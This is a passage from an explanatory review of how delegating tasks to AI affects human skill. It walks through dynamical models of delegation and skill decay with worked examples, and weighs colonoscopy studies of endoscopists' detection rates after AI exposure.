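A reader who delegates scans and supervises the AI uses several skills, and supervising does not exercise them equally.

The most obvious way to build skill is to carry out the task. A reader working alone searches the whole image, notices anything unusual and decides what it is. A reader checking an AI that has already marked a suspicious spot still practises deciding what the spot is, but may not search the rest of the image. Supervising therefore maintains recognition better than search. People can also learn from seeing good work. In an experiment in *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), people who only saw a cover letter written by AI later wrote as well as people who had practised with the AI tool. A reader might similarly learn from an AI's clear reports, though it is harder to see from a finished report how someone searched the scan.

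Diagnosing a fault means working out why the system went wrong and whether it will do so again. For example, the AI might misread images from a new scanner. A reader can practise this only on failures they notice. If a reader delegates 60 scans a day and the AI gets 4% of them wrong, it makes about 12 errors in a five-day week. A reader who catches three quarters of these has about nine to learn from, while one who catches a quarter has about three. Both would have fewer if the AI were more accurate.

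Supervision should mostly exercise the skill of judging another's output. A reader who checks carefully and later learns the correct diagnosis could become better at spotting the AI's typical mistakes than a colleague who never uses it. Approving answers without looking gives no such practice, and neither does checking without feedback, because the reader never finds out which judgements were wrong. Judging also depends partly on being able to do the task. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) mentions a doctor in specialist training whose AI-generated note was "flawless" in structure and detail, but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it.

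Finally, readers need to know their own limits to tell when to ask for help or distrust their first impression. People learn this by comparing how sure they were with how often they were right. An AI that supplies the answer before the reader has committed to one removes half of that comparison. Many people misjudge their own performance even without AI. In a 2019 study that Tsim and colleagues cite, 95% to 98% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated how well they had done with simulated patients.

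This division is based on reasoning about what supervising involves, and researchers have not measured how fast each skill fades under delegation. Cash and colleagues call the differences between perceptual, motor, mental and self-monitoring skills an open question.

### Partial practice on an unusual mix of cases

In retention studies, researchers typically train people, stop the practice and test them later. But a reader who delegates 60 of 100 daily scans still reads 40. The learn-forget curve model treats that reader as never taking a break, so it predicts slower improvement but no forgetting. That underestimates the forgetting, though treating the reader as someone who has stopped would overestimate it.

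The closest evidence comes from studies in which people could occasionally use the skill. In Tatel's analysis, their accuracy declined more slowly than that of people who had no chance to use it, by 0.06 standard deviations per month, a large difference when the average decline was 0.08. The benefit for speed was small and could have been due to chance. Tatel compared different studies rather than assigning people to different amounts of practice, so the studies may have differed in other ways. The result still suggests that a little practice protects accuracy well, but it does not show how much is enough for a complex skill such as reading scans.

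The delegation level also doesn't specify which cases the reader keeps. Suppose one scan in 2,000 shows a particular rare tumour. A reader who reads all 100 scans each day sees that tumour about once every 20 working days. The table shows how often the reader would see it after delegating 60% of the scans in different ways.

| How the hospital chooses the delegated scans | How often the reader sees the tumour |
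|---|---|
| The AI takes scans at random | Every 50 working days |
| The AI takes every scan of the affected organ | Never |
| The AI takes clear cases, and this tumour always looks ambiguous | Every 20 working days |

The delegation level is 0.6 in every row, but only the middle row resembles a typical retention study, and only for one organ. In the last row, the reader keeps practising on the tumour but sees far fewer normal scans. They might come to expect disease too often and raise more false alarms when they return to ordinary lists. Retention research mostly measures how much of a skill people have kept, rather than whether it has become suited to a different set of cases.

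### Would the reader notice?

In 2024, Brooke Macnamara and colleagues argued that AI assistance may speed up the loss of skill without the user realising it. They start from the finding that unused skills fade, especially mental ones, and add that people can stop using part of a skill while still doing the job. A surgeon may still operate every day while an AI chooses the next step, just as a pilot on a highly automated flight still sits at the controls. The researchers expect AI assistants to cause greater losses than older automation did because the assistants take over more of the judgement.

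Users might not notice that they are losing skill. People who stop doing a job know that they are out of practice, but a reader who works with a good AI keeps producing accurate reports, which look like evidence of their own skill. Trainees could likewise mistake the quality of assisted work for their own understanding.

Macnamara and colleagues presented this as a hypothesis and reported no new data. They knew of no research at the time on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. Cash and colleagues, who include Macnamara, describe later studies that found signs of lost skill among doctors and of poorer learning among students. Results vary with the task and the kind of help. *Learning with AI Assistance*, a 2024 experiment with a game by Karny, Mayer and colleagues, found that an assistant that suggested the best moves neither harmed nor improved learning. None of these studies tested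 whether AI causes more decay than older automation.

The evidence that people fail to notice their own skill loss is indirect. Tsim and colleagues cite work in which people who relied more on AI were worse at detecting its errors but no less confident. This fits the hypothesis, but detecting an AI's errors is a different skill from working without it. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were concerned about the general risk of losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Someone can have that concern and still misjudge how much skill they have lost.

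To test this directly, researchers could ask readers to predict their scores on a set of scans, have them read the scans without AI, and repeat both steps a year later with comparable scans. Only some of the readers would use AI during that year. If the AI users' scores fell relative to the others' while their predictions stayed the same, the result would strongly support the hypothesis.

What readers believe about their own skill also affects how much they practise. Huang and Vishnoi point out that models of learning and forgetting usually treat the amount of practice as set externally. Readers who can choose which scans to delegate set that amount themselves, and those who do not notice their skill declining have no reason to take any scans back.

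## How delegation and skill drive each other

Huang and Vishnoi describe how skill and delegation affect each other with two equations, one for each. In their model, two people who start with the same skill but slightly different habits can diverge until one is highly skilled and works alone, while the other delegates everything and cannot do the job.

### The two equations

Skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance without AI. The delegation level is p, and the AI has a fixed skill, θₐ, on the same scale as the operator's. An operator of skill θ has an expected loss of (1 − θ)² per task, so a reader of skill 0.4 has a loss of 0.36, and an AI of skill 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Skill and delegation change at these rates:

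rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents learning. Operators learn only from the tasks they keep, and they learn more when they are further from perfect, because they learn more from larger errors. The term Δpθ represents forgetting, which increases with delegation and with how much skill they have to lose. Δ sets the strength of forgetting relative to learning.

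In the second equation, delegation rises when the AI's loss is lower than the operator's and falls when it is higher, and κ sets how quickly habits respond. The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) keep θ and p between 0 and 1.

These equations rest on four simplifying assumptions. The first is that operators learn nothing from a delegated task, even if they check the answer carefully. The second is that operators delegate tasks at random, so they never keep only the hard ones. The third is that someone marks every output promptly, whereas an image reader may wait a year to learn about a missed tumour. The fourth is that operators respond only to current performance, without considering how delegation will affect their skill.

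The factor θ(1 − θ) also makes beginners learn slowly. Without AI, skill in this model grows fastest at θ = 1/3, while in the classic learning curves people improve fastest at the start. Huang and Vishnoi chose the factor to keep skill within its limits and do not present it as a finding about how people learn.

### A fixed delegation level

Suppose a hospital sets the delegation level and never changes it. Skill then settles where learning and forgetting balance:

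long-run skill = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

With Δ = 2, skill settles at 0.82 when a person delegates 10% of the work and at 0.33 when they delegate 50%. The image reader who delegates 60 of every 100 scans would settle at 0.25. Initial skill doesn't affect the final level, so a trainee and a senior reader who delegate the same share of their work end up equally skilled. If the hospital later lowers that share, their skill rises again.

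Δ strongly affects long-run skill, which for the reader who delegates 60% is 0.57 if Δ is 0.5 and 0.87 if Δ is 0.1. Huang and Vishnoi use Δ = 2 as an illustration and do not estimate it from real people.

### When operators adjust it themselves

If delegation responds to performance, the model has two stable outcomes. The operator either has full skill and delegates nothing, or has no skill and delegates everything.

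A reader who outperforms the AI delegates less, practises more and pulls further ahead. A reader who does worse than the AI delegates more, but if they still do most scans themselves, they may learn fast enough to overtake it before their habit of delegating grows too strong.

There is an equilibrium between the two stable outcomes, where the operator's skill equals the AI's skill, θₐ, and delegation is (1 − θₐ) / (1 − θₐ + Δθₐ). If θₐ = 0.5 and Δ = 2, delegation at this point is 0.33. The operator is as good as the AI, so they have no reason to delegate more or less, and their skill stays constant because learning offsets forgetting. This equilibrium is a saddle point, so almost any small disturbance moves the operator away from it and towards one of the stable outcomes.

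A boundary through the saddle separates the starting points that lead to high skill from those that lead to low skill. It rises with skill, so more skilled operators can delegate more without ending up at low skill. With κ = 3, its slope at the saddle is about 0.96. For a trainee of skill 0.4, a straight line with that slope puts the boundary at a delegation level of 0.33 − 0.1 × 0.96, or about 0.24. This approximation works well near the saddle, but the true boundary curves to meet zero delegation at zero skill and full delegation at full skill.

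Two trainees start with a skill of 0.4, one delegating 30% of scans and the other 15%. Solving the equations numerically gives the following paths. For comparison, we include a trainee who never uses AI. The model's time units do not correspond to months or years.

| Time | Trainee who starts at 30% | Trainee who starts at 15% | Trainee without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Skill 0.40, delegation 0.30 | Skill 0.40, delegation 0.15 | Skill 0.40 |
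| 1 | Skill 0.43, delegation 0.36 | Skill 0.48, delegation 0.18 | Skill 0.53 |
| 5 | Skill 0.35, delegation 0.65 | Skill 0.67, delegation 0.08 | Skill 0.80 |
| 10 | Skill 0.11, delegation 1.00 | Skill 0.83, delegation 0.01 | Skill 0.89 |

Both trainees who use AI improve at first and delegate a little more, so a supervisor who tested them at time 1 would see nothing alarming. The second trainee then overtakes the AI and gradually stops using it, but the first never does.

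Real habits are less regular than this, so Huang and Vishnoi also simulated delegation with random variation. The two outcomes remained, and the chance of reaching high skill changed sharply near the boundary. Adjusting delegation quickly is risky for operators who are worse than the AI, because they delegate more before they have had time to learn, but it protects operators who are better than the AI.

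### Why a better AI is riskier for skill

Raising the AI's skill from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the saddle to skill 0.8 and delegation 0.11. The boundary rises with skill, so for anyone less skilled than the AI it is at most 0.11. The trainee who started at 15% delegation and became highly skilled with the weaker AI would now end up with low skill.

Huang and Vishnoi prove that this holds generally. A better AI enlarges the set of starting points that lead to low skill, and as the AI approaches perfection, that set grows to include almost all of them. An operator keeps delegating more until their skill exceeds the AI's, which takes longer when the AI is better.

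A better AI can also hide the loss of skill for longer. Using AI improves the work at first. The trainee who delegates 30% to an AI of skill 0.5 starts with an average loss of 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.327, compared with 0.36 for the trainee without AI. But the trainee without AI learns faster, and Huang and Vishnoi prove that the advantage of using AI ends by the time that trainee is as good as the AI. Starting from skill 0.4, catching up takes 0.7 units of time if the AI's skill is 0.5, 5.1 units if it is 0.8, and 10.9 if it is 0.9. A hospital that compared only finished reports could find the AI users ahead for much of that time.

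Low skill does less harm, however, if the AI is good. Someone who delegates everything has the same loss as the AI, which is 0.25 when the AI's skill is 0.5 and 0.01 when it is 0.9. In the model, a better AI therefore makes people more likely to lose their skill, but the lost skill matters less as long as the AI is working and nobody has to catch its mistakes.

### Ways to move the boundary

One way to protect skill in the model is to add a penalty to each delegated task, such as an extra step in the software or a reward for practice that the operator gives up by delegating. A penalty of 0.11 raises the apparent loss of the AI in the first example from 0.25 to 0.36, which makes an AI of skill 0.5 as tempting as one of skill 0.4. The boundary at skill 0.4 then rises from 0.24 to 0.43, and the trainee who started at 30% becomes highly skilled.

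Huang and Vishnoi also consider penalising AI-generated work when a teacher detects it. With their penalty, the teacher would have to detect 44% of such work to match the effect of the cost of 0.11. Such a penalty may suit homework, but it makes little sense for a hospital that bought the AI for its readers to use.

In their third proposal, operators respond more strongly to evidence that the AI does worse than they do. When Huang and Vishnoi doubled this response, more starting points led to high skill. But the equations imply that only operators who start out better than the AI benefit. Others see no such evidence until they overtake the AI, and by then they are already on course for high skill. The rule therefore doesn't help the trainee who starts at skill 0.4 and delegates 30%, though practising before getting access to the AI could.

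### A manager who knows the cost

The operators in this model lose their skill partly because they do not look ahead. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, ask what happens if the person who sets the delegation level knows exactly how skill will change. Their decision-maker maximises a worker's output over time and gives less weight to output that comes later. At any moment,

output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

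u is the delegation level and S is the worker's skill. The first term is the worker's own contribution. In the second term, α is what the AI adds regardless of who uses it, βS is what it adds through the worker's judgement, and γ makes each further increase in delegation less useful, because people hand over the easiest tasks first.

Skill moves towards 1 − u times the worker's potential, where u is the share of work delegated. A worker who delegates half of the work eventually has half of their potential skill. Huang and Vishnoi's formula for fixed delegation gives the same result when Δ = 1.

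Suppose the worker's potential is 1, and α, β and γ are all 1. The learning rate is 0.3 per year, and the manager discounts the future at 10% per year. The best constant delegation level is then 0.125. Output jumps from 1 to 1.11 when the AI arrives. Skill then falls slowly to 0.875. Output drops below its original level after about seven years and eventually settles at 0.98. The manager still values the whole path of output at 10.16, compared with 10 without AI, because the gains come first. A manager who fully understood the skill loss would therefore still adopt the AI, even though the worker ends up permanently less productive.

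A manager with a short horizon would delegate more than the worker would, because the gains come while the manager is still there and much of the harm comes later. In Caosun and Aral's example, where the AI is somewhat more useful to skilled workers, a worker planning a ten-year career would choose a delegation level of 0.14 and end up with a skill of 0.86. A manager who expects to stay for three years would choose 0.26, and the worker's skill would fall to 0.75.

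Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only for cases where AI leaves the worker worse off over their whole career than they would have been without it. Workers who set their own delegation level and care only about output never fall into the trap, because they could always choose not to use the AI. The trap requires a manager who is more impatient than the worker, or one who ignores benefits that skill brings the worker, such as being able to change employer.

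### Who delegates more, the novice or the expert?

Caosun and Aral find two stable outcomes only when the AI is much more useful to unskilled workers than to skilled ones, and useful enough that the least skilled hand everything over to it. In one of their examples, workers whose skill starts below a third of its potential lose all of it, and the rest reach their full potential. The decision-makers in these cases look ahead, so two outcomes can arise without short-sightedness.

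If the AI is more useful to skilled workers, the feedback loop between delegation and skill is self-correcting. Skilled workers use the AI heavily and lose some skill, which makes the AI less useful to them, so they use it less and regain skill. Workers with the same potential all end up at the same skill level, regardless of where they started.

Whether the loop reinforces or corrects itself therefore depends largely on whether less skilled or more skilled people delegate more. Huang and Vishnoi assume that weaker operators have more reason to delegate. They also tried a version in which a skilled user gets better results from the AI, and still found two outcomes. Even in that version, people who are better than the AI cut back on using it. Caosun and Aral cite research by Sarkar (2026) that found both patterns in programming. Less experienced developers accepted more suggestions from autocompletion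 tools, while experienced developers accepted more from AI agents. Programming could have a self-reinforcing loop with autocompletion and a self-correcting loop with agents.

A radiology department could check its own records for these patterns. If trainees delegate more than senior readers on comparable scans, the risk of a split is higher. This comparison is only a rough guide, since trainees may also delegate more because they have less time or a supervisor tells them to.

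### How hard is it to come back?

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) adds social pressure to the loop. In its model, people delegate more when the AI is more capable than they are and when others around them delegate. Someone slightly better than the AI may therefore still hand over more and more work. As in Huang and Vishnoi's model, there are two stable outcomes, full skill and near-total dependence.

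Their equation for skill, in the notation used above, is

rate of change of θ = a(θ + ε)(1 − θ)(1 − p) − bθp

where a is the learning rate, b is the forgetting rate and ε is a small number, usually 0.01, that represents what a person with no skill can still learn through education. Someone who has lost everything and stops delegating begins to relearn at only 1% of the rate a. Park and colleagues conclude that dependence is nearly irreversible, and write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover.

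The equation supports this less strongly than the wording suggests. Relearning speeds up as skill returns. With no delegation, reaching a skill of 0.5 takes 4.6/a units of time from zero and 2.1/a from 0.1, where a is the learning rate. Losing all skill, rather than falling to 0.1, therefore roughly doubles the recovery time. In Park and colleagues' sensitivity analysis, recovery takes 28 to 78 time units, depending on ε. Dependence lasts in their model mainly because people keep delegating while the AI is available.

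Caosun and Aral assume much easier recovery. At their illustrative learning rate, a worker who stops using AI regains half of the lost skill in about 2.3 years, and recovery from zero skill is no slower. Neither model includes the fast relearning of old skills that memory researchers have observed since the nineteenth century, so both may underestimate how quickly experienced readers recover when they return to unaided work.

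Park and colleagues also report a sudden collapse in skill when AI capability passes about 0.85 of expert level. In simulations of 100 people, average skill was 0.59 at a capability of 0.85 and 0.16 at 0.90. The equations without random variation have no such threshold below a capability of 1, but in the simulations chance events cause the collapse at a lower capability. The threshold moves between roughly 0.82 and 0.92 as other parameters change. It is a prediction about a group of simulated people, so a hospital could not use it as a safety limit for an AI product.

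To test their model, Park and colleagues fitted only its skill equation to 102 national results from the PISA tests of school mathematics in 15 countries, using each country's internet adoption as the measure of delegation. The equation explained 94.6% of the variation with three parameters. But internet adoption is a poor measure of how much people delegate mathematics, and because the equation took delegation as an input, the fit cannot show whether falling skill leads to more delegation. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the two outcomes or the threshold.

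People may also use the time they save to build another skill. When Park and colleagues modelled two skills, total skill could rise slightly if people put all the time saved on one into the other. The gain disappeared once the AI could do both. For a radiologist, the second skill might be talking to patients or planning treatment, and the benefit would last only as long as the hospital needed people for that work.

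### Models with other starting points

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) models general abilities instead of skill at one task. Its state variables are fluid intelligence (reasoning in new situations), crystallised intelligence (knowledge gained through learning and experience) and machine capability. Each human ability supports the other, and AI can strengthen or weaken these links.

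In the model, AI can improve people's abilities as well as damage them. When Jolakoski and colleagues strengthened any one of the links, both abilities settled at higher levels than without AI, and when they weakened any one, both settled at lower levels. Under some conditions the stable state disappears, and under others the two abilities rise and fall in cycles. The effect of AI grows with its capability relative to people. At the benchmark scores Jolakoski and colleagues use, the effect is about 8% of its maximum, and it would reach 50% if AI matched their combined measure of human ability.

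The researchers choose whether AI strengthens or weakens each link, so the model shows what follows from their assumption about AI's effects but provides no evidence for that assumption. The parameters are illustrative and none of the equations includes a delegation level, so a hospital cannot use the model to work out how many scans its readers can safely hand over.

Tuck School of Business' *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, a podcast about a working paper by James Siderius, Rob Shumsky and Alva Taylor, argues instead that AI is most dangerous when it is reliable enough for people to stop paying attention but still makes mistakes that matter. The paper models a firm whose workers do not bear the full cost of mistakes. They check an AI that is predictably bad, and a perfect AI needs no checking. When the AI is between the two, the firm must pay more to keep workers engaged, so a better AI can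 reduce its profits.

The Tuck researchers consider the firm's losses, which depend on the AI's remaining mistakes as well as the workers' skill. Their result may therefore be compatible with Huang and Vishnoi's finding that the risk to skill keeps growing as AI improves. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, more people end up with low skill as the AI improves, including almost everyone when it is near-perfect, but fewer errors remain in the work. The combined harm could well be greatest when the AI is moderately good.

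Shumsky adds that making a skill easier to relearn can reduce vigilance, because workers expect to catch up later. For complex tasks, the Tuck model often produces a sharp divide in which firms employ either mostly non-experts who rely on AI or highly skilled experts who stay engaged. The other models have two similar outcomes, but in this one the firm's incentives help produce the split.

### What would happen to a tired reader?

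Huang and Vishnoi note that their measure of loss could include time and effort, but they do not model effort separately. Caosun and Aral mention mental fatigue in their discussion but leave it out of their equations. Yet a tired reader has a reason to delegate even when they are better than the AI.

If delegating a scan spares a tired reader effort worth 0.09 on Huang and Vishnoi's scale of loss, an AI of skill 0.5 is as tempting to that reader as one of skill 0.6 is to a rested reader. At skill 0.4, the delegation rate above which a trainee ends up with low skill then falls from 24% to about 12%, so the trainee who started by delegating 15% now ends up with low skill. This assumes that the trainee is always tired. Occasional fatigue would have a smaller effect, but trainees in a department with permanently long lists might be tired nearly all the time.

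Huang and Vishnoi's model includes trust only indirectly, in a variant where operators can misjudge the AI's skill. When operators overestimated it, more of them ended up with low skill. A reader who overlooks the AI's mistakes could overestimate it in this way, but the variant treats the mistaken belief as a fixed number that doesn't change with experience.

Some models combine two of fatigue, trust and skill. The warehouse simulation described earlier updates fatigue and trust, and the factory model by Jaber, Givi and Neumann combines fatigue with learning and forgetting. None of the delegation models above includes all three either. A joint model would have to cover the very different time scales on which the three change, and would need repeated measurements of all of them in the same people.

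### Is unaided skill really perfect?

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, anyone who works without AI for long enough reaches perfect skill, but real readers level off below that. If a reader's skill cannot rise above 0.7 and the AI's skill is 0.8, the reader never overtakes the AI, so delegation keeps rising and low skill is the only stable outcome. The model's central prediction of two stable outcomes therefore applies only to tasks at which a well-practised person can still beat the AI.

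The assumption also makes delegation look worse in the long run than it may be, because Huang and Vishnoi compare an AI user with someone who eventually makes no errors. A person who delegates everything to an AI of skill 0.8 produces better work than a reader whose skill levels off at 0.7, with a loss of 0.04 instead of 0.09. But the hospital gives up the ability to manage without the AI and to notice when it is wrong.

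At the other extreme, the model reduces people who delegate everything to zero skill, though this is easier to relax. Huang and Vishnoi show that the low outcome rises above zero if people retain some basic skill or learn something by studying the AI's answers. With Δ = 2 and an AI of skill 0.5, learning from the AI at half the strength of forgetting would raise the low outcome to 0.17, but there would still be two outcomes.

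### Evidence from store managers

A study of 875 store managers gives some evidence for the delegation half of the loop. It followed the managers over time as they decided whether to delegate decisions to an AI system, and used a hidden Markov model to infer their willingness to delegate, the hidden state, from their behaviour. Managers who recognised the AI's capability became more willing to delegate and worked with it more, while others reduced its role. The managers' ratings of the AI affected their willingness to delegate, which in turn affected their ratings.

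A self-reinforcing loop would produce this sort of polarisation. But the reported results cover only willingness to delegate, ratings of the AI and performance. They don't include how well the managers would have decided without the AI, so they cannot show that the keen delegators lost skill or that losing skill made them delegate more. The loop the researchers describe depends on opinions of the AI and could work even if nobody's skill changed.

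Managers who were very willing to delegate also tended to perform better than the others. This fits the early gains in Huang and Vishnoi's model, but it could equally be because the AI makes these decisions better than most managers do, or because better managers are more likely to adopt it.

### What would refute the two outcomes?

To confirm the model, researchers need to show that people with similar ability and workload settle at different levels of delegation and skill because they started at different levels. Finding that some people delegate a lot and have little skill, while others do the opposite, would not be enough. People differ in ability and workload, and each person might have a single stable level.

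Researchers could test whether skill and delegation settle into one outcome or two by randomly assigning readers of similar skill to delegate either 10% or 40% of their scans for several months, then letting everyone choose freely. If there are two outcomes and the groups start on opposite sides of the boundary between them, their skill and delegation should stay apart or move further apart afterwards. If there is only one, the groups should gradually converge. Complete convergence would refute the prediction of two outcomes for that task and range of starting points. The researchers would first have to estimate the boundary from other readers, because groups that start on the same side should converge even if there are two outcomes.

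Huang and Vishnoi say it would also count against their model if early delegation had no effect on later skill among people who started equally skilled, if the estimated boundary failed to predict who keeps their skill, or if that boundary did not move when a better AI arrived. They describe how to estimate the model's parameters from records of delegated tasks and errors, but demonstrate the method only on invented data.

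Any such study needs to measure skill with the AI switched off. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes measuring drift in skill as the change in unaided performance between two tests, divided by the time between them. A reader whose unaided accuracy fell from 80% to 74% in two years would have a drift of −3 percentage points per year. The tests should use randomly chosen scans, because the scans that readers choose not to delegate may be unusually easy or hard.

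The study would also have to run long enough for any loss of skill to appear. In the worked example, the trainee who eventually lost nearly all their skill was still more skilled at time 1 than at the start, so a trial that ended then would have recorded an improvement.

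## What has been measured when the automation is taken away

The most direct measurements of unaided work after a period with AI come from colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor, called an endoscopist, looks for polyps (growths on the bowel wall) and removes those that could turn into cancer. An AI can help by drawing a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp. Endoscopists can do the same examination with the AI switched off, and many hospitals already record how often endoscopists find polyps.

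An endoscopist delegates part of the search to the AI in every examination, whereas the image reader hands over whole cases. The AI can only mark what the endoscopist brings into view.

### Two colonoscopy studies

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 for a trial in which they used it on some days and not on others. In the three months before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma (a growth that can develop into cancer) or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%).

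Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. The six who had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial are the best comparison for the Polish group.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced endoscopists |
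|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 6 |
| Examinations without AI | 1,443 | 2,120 |
| What counts as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| Detection without AI afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Use of AI during the second measurement | On other days | None |

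An odds ratio of 1 means no change, and a lower value means detection became less likely. The two results are compatible, although only the Polish fall is statistically significant. Their odds ratio intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. In percentage points, the Polish interval is a fall of 1.6 to 10.5, and a simple calculation from the Norwegian counts gives a range from a fall of 4.9 to a rise of 2.7. A true fall of three percentage points in both countries would fit both sets of data.

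Poland's odds ratio is 0.70 without adjustment for patients' characteristics. Dividing it by Norway's gives 0.75, with an interval of roughly 0.55 to 1.03, so the difference between the countries could be due to chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because both analyses allow endoscopists different starting rates but estimate one change for all of them.

### Why the results might differ

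If the difference is real, it could come from what the researchers counted. The Polish rate includes adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian rate includes only polyps that the endoscopist judged by eye to be at least 5 mm across. Many of the extra polyps found with AI are very small. If endoscopists came to rely on AI to find these, working without it would lower the Polish rate but hardly affect the Norwegian one.

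The Polish data fit this explanation but cannot confirm it. Advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, were found at almost the same rate, 0.062 per examination before AI and 0.063 afterwards. However, the interval around that difference includes a rise or fall of about half.

The mix of patients in the Polish study also changed. The country suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but their median age was 59 instead of 62. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. At those rates, a five-point drop in the share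 of older patients would lower detection by only about one point, so age alone is unlikely to explain the six-point fall. The reason for the examination may also matter, but the researchers did not know it for more than a third of patients.

Detection rates on days with AI are another reason to suspect that patients or working conditions changed. On those days, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is more than on AI-free days but less than the 28.4% before the AI was introduced. An earlier trial of the same product had found a relative increase of about 20%, which would have raised 28.4% to about 34%. If the AI had weakened only unaided searching, endoscopists using it should have done at least as well as they did before it was introduced. Different patients or hastier examinations would lower detection on both kinds of day, but so would less careful searching throughout.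 The shortfall on AI days could also be chance, since its interval just includes no change.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers differences between the patients a major concern, even after statistical adjustments. Zhou also notes that the Polish study did not report withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera back. Without it, readers cannot tell whether the endoscopists were hurrying.

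A few people account for much of the fall. Detection by the five female endoscopists dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while detection by the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean could explain those falls, since unusually high rates tend to move back towards the average even if nobody's skill has changed.

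The mix of patients in Norway also changed. In the last phase, fewer of the experienced endoscopists' patients came for a check after earlier polyps or cancer. Endoscopists find polyps in these patients about twice as often as in patients with symptoms. If the detection rate for each type of patient had stayed at its average, the change in mix alone would have lowered the overall rate by about 0.6 percentage points, around half of the 1.1-point fall that Pedersen and colleagues observed.

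Everyone in both studies worked without AI first, and neither study followed similar endoscopists who never received it, so the effect of AI can't be separated from other changes over time. This matters most for the seven less experienced Norwegians, whose last phase came 17 months after their first on average. They found polyps in 31.9% of patients before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. After allowing for differences between endoscopists, the odds of detection were almost the same in the first and last phases (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34). But people who are still learning might be expected to improve in 17 months, so similar odds could hide slower learning. Three of the seven also performed only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase.

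Pedersen and colleagues emphasise another difference: when researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Regular AI use might weaken unaided searching only while that use continues. The Norwegian figures are averages over the whole last phase, so they could also hide a short dip at its start.

A Japanese study counts somewhat against this explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one centre that used AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 similar ones without it. Unaided detection did not decline over that time. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the centre introduced AI even seemed to get better at unaided detection.

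*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, notes that the study covered a single centre and that developers of the AI were on the research team. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that endoscopists found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the examinations without AI, and suggests that AI may distract them with trivial polyps. Cancers are usually harder to overlook than small polyps, however, so another possibility is that the rooms received different patients despite the matching. The steady unaided detection rate would then be less reassuring.

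If AI did cause the fall in detection in Poland, trials may have exaggerated its benefit. After AI was introduced, it appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but the endoscopists had achieved 28.4% before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that using AI may have lowered unaided detection in the comparison groups of earlier trials. As Zhou replies, this depends on whether the endoscopists in those groups had been using AI, which would need checking trial by trial.

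### Lost skill or withheld effort?

If detection really did fall on AI-free days, the cause could be that endoscopists were searching less carefully, rather than that they had become less able to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues propose that people who rely on AI may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it.

They cite two experiments in support. In one, from 2022, endoscopists moved their eyes a shorter distance across the screen when they used AI. In the other, from 2020, readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Both experiments studied people who had AI or expected it, so neither shows how people search when they know they are on their own.

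van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, offer a more favourable interpretation that they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend more to others, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel surface. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. The Polish study did not measure whether the endoscopists got better at anything else. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to establish whether the effect is genuine.

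A detection rate cannot separate effort from skill because finding an adenoma, like catching an AI's mistake, takes both looking and recognising. Suppose endoscopists look properly at 80% of the adenomas in their patients and recognise 90% of those, so they find 72% overall. That figure drops to 57% if they become less careful and look properly at only 63%, or if they still look properly at 80% but recognise only 71% of those. Either change reduces detection by about a fifth, roughly the size of the fall in the Polish study.

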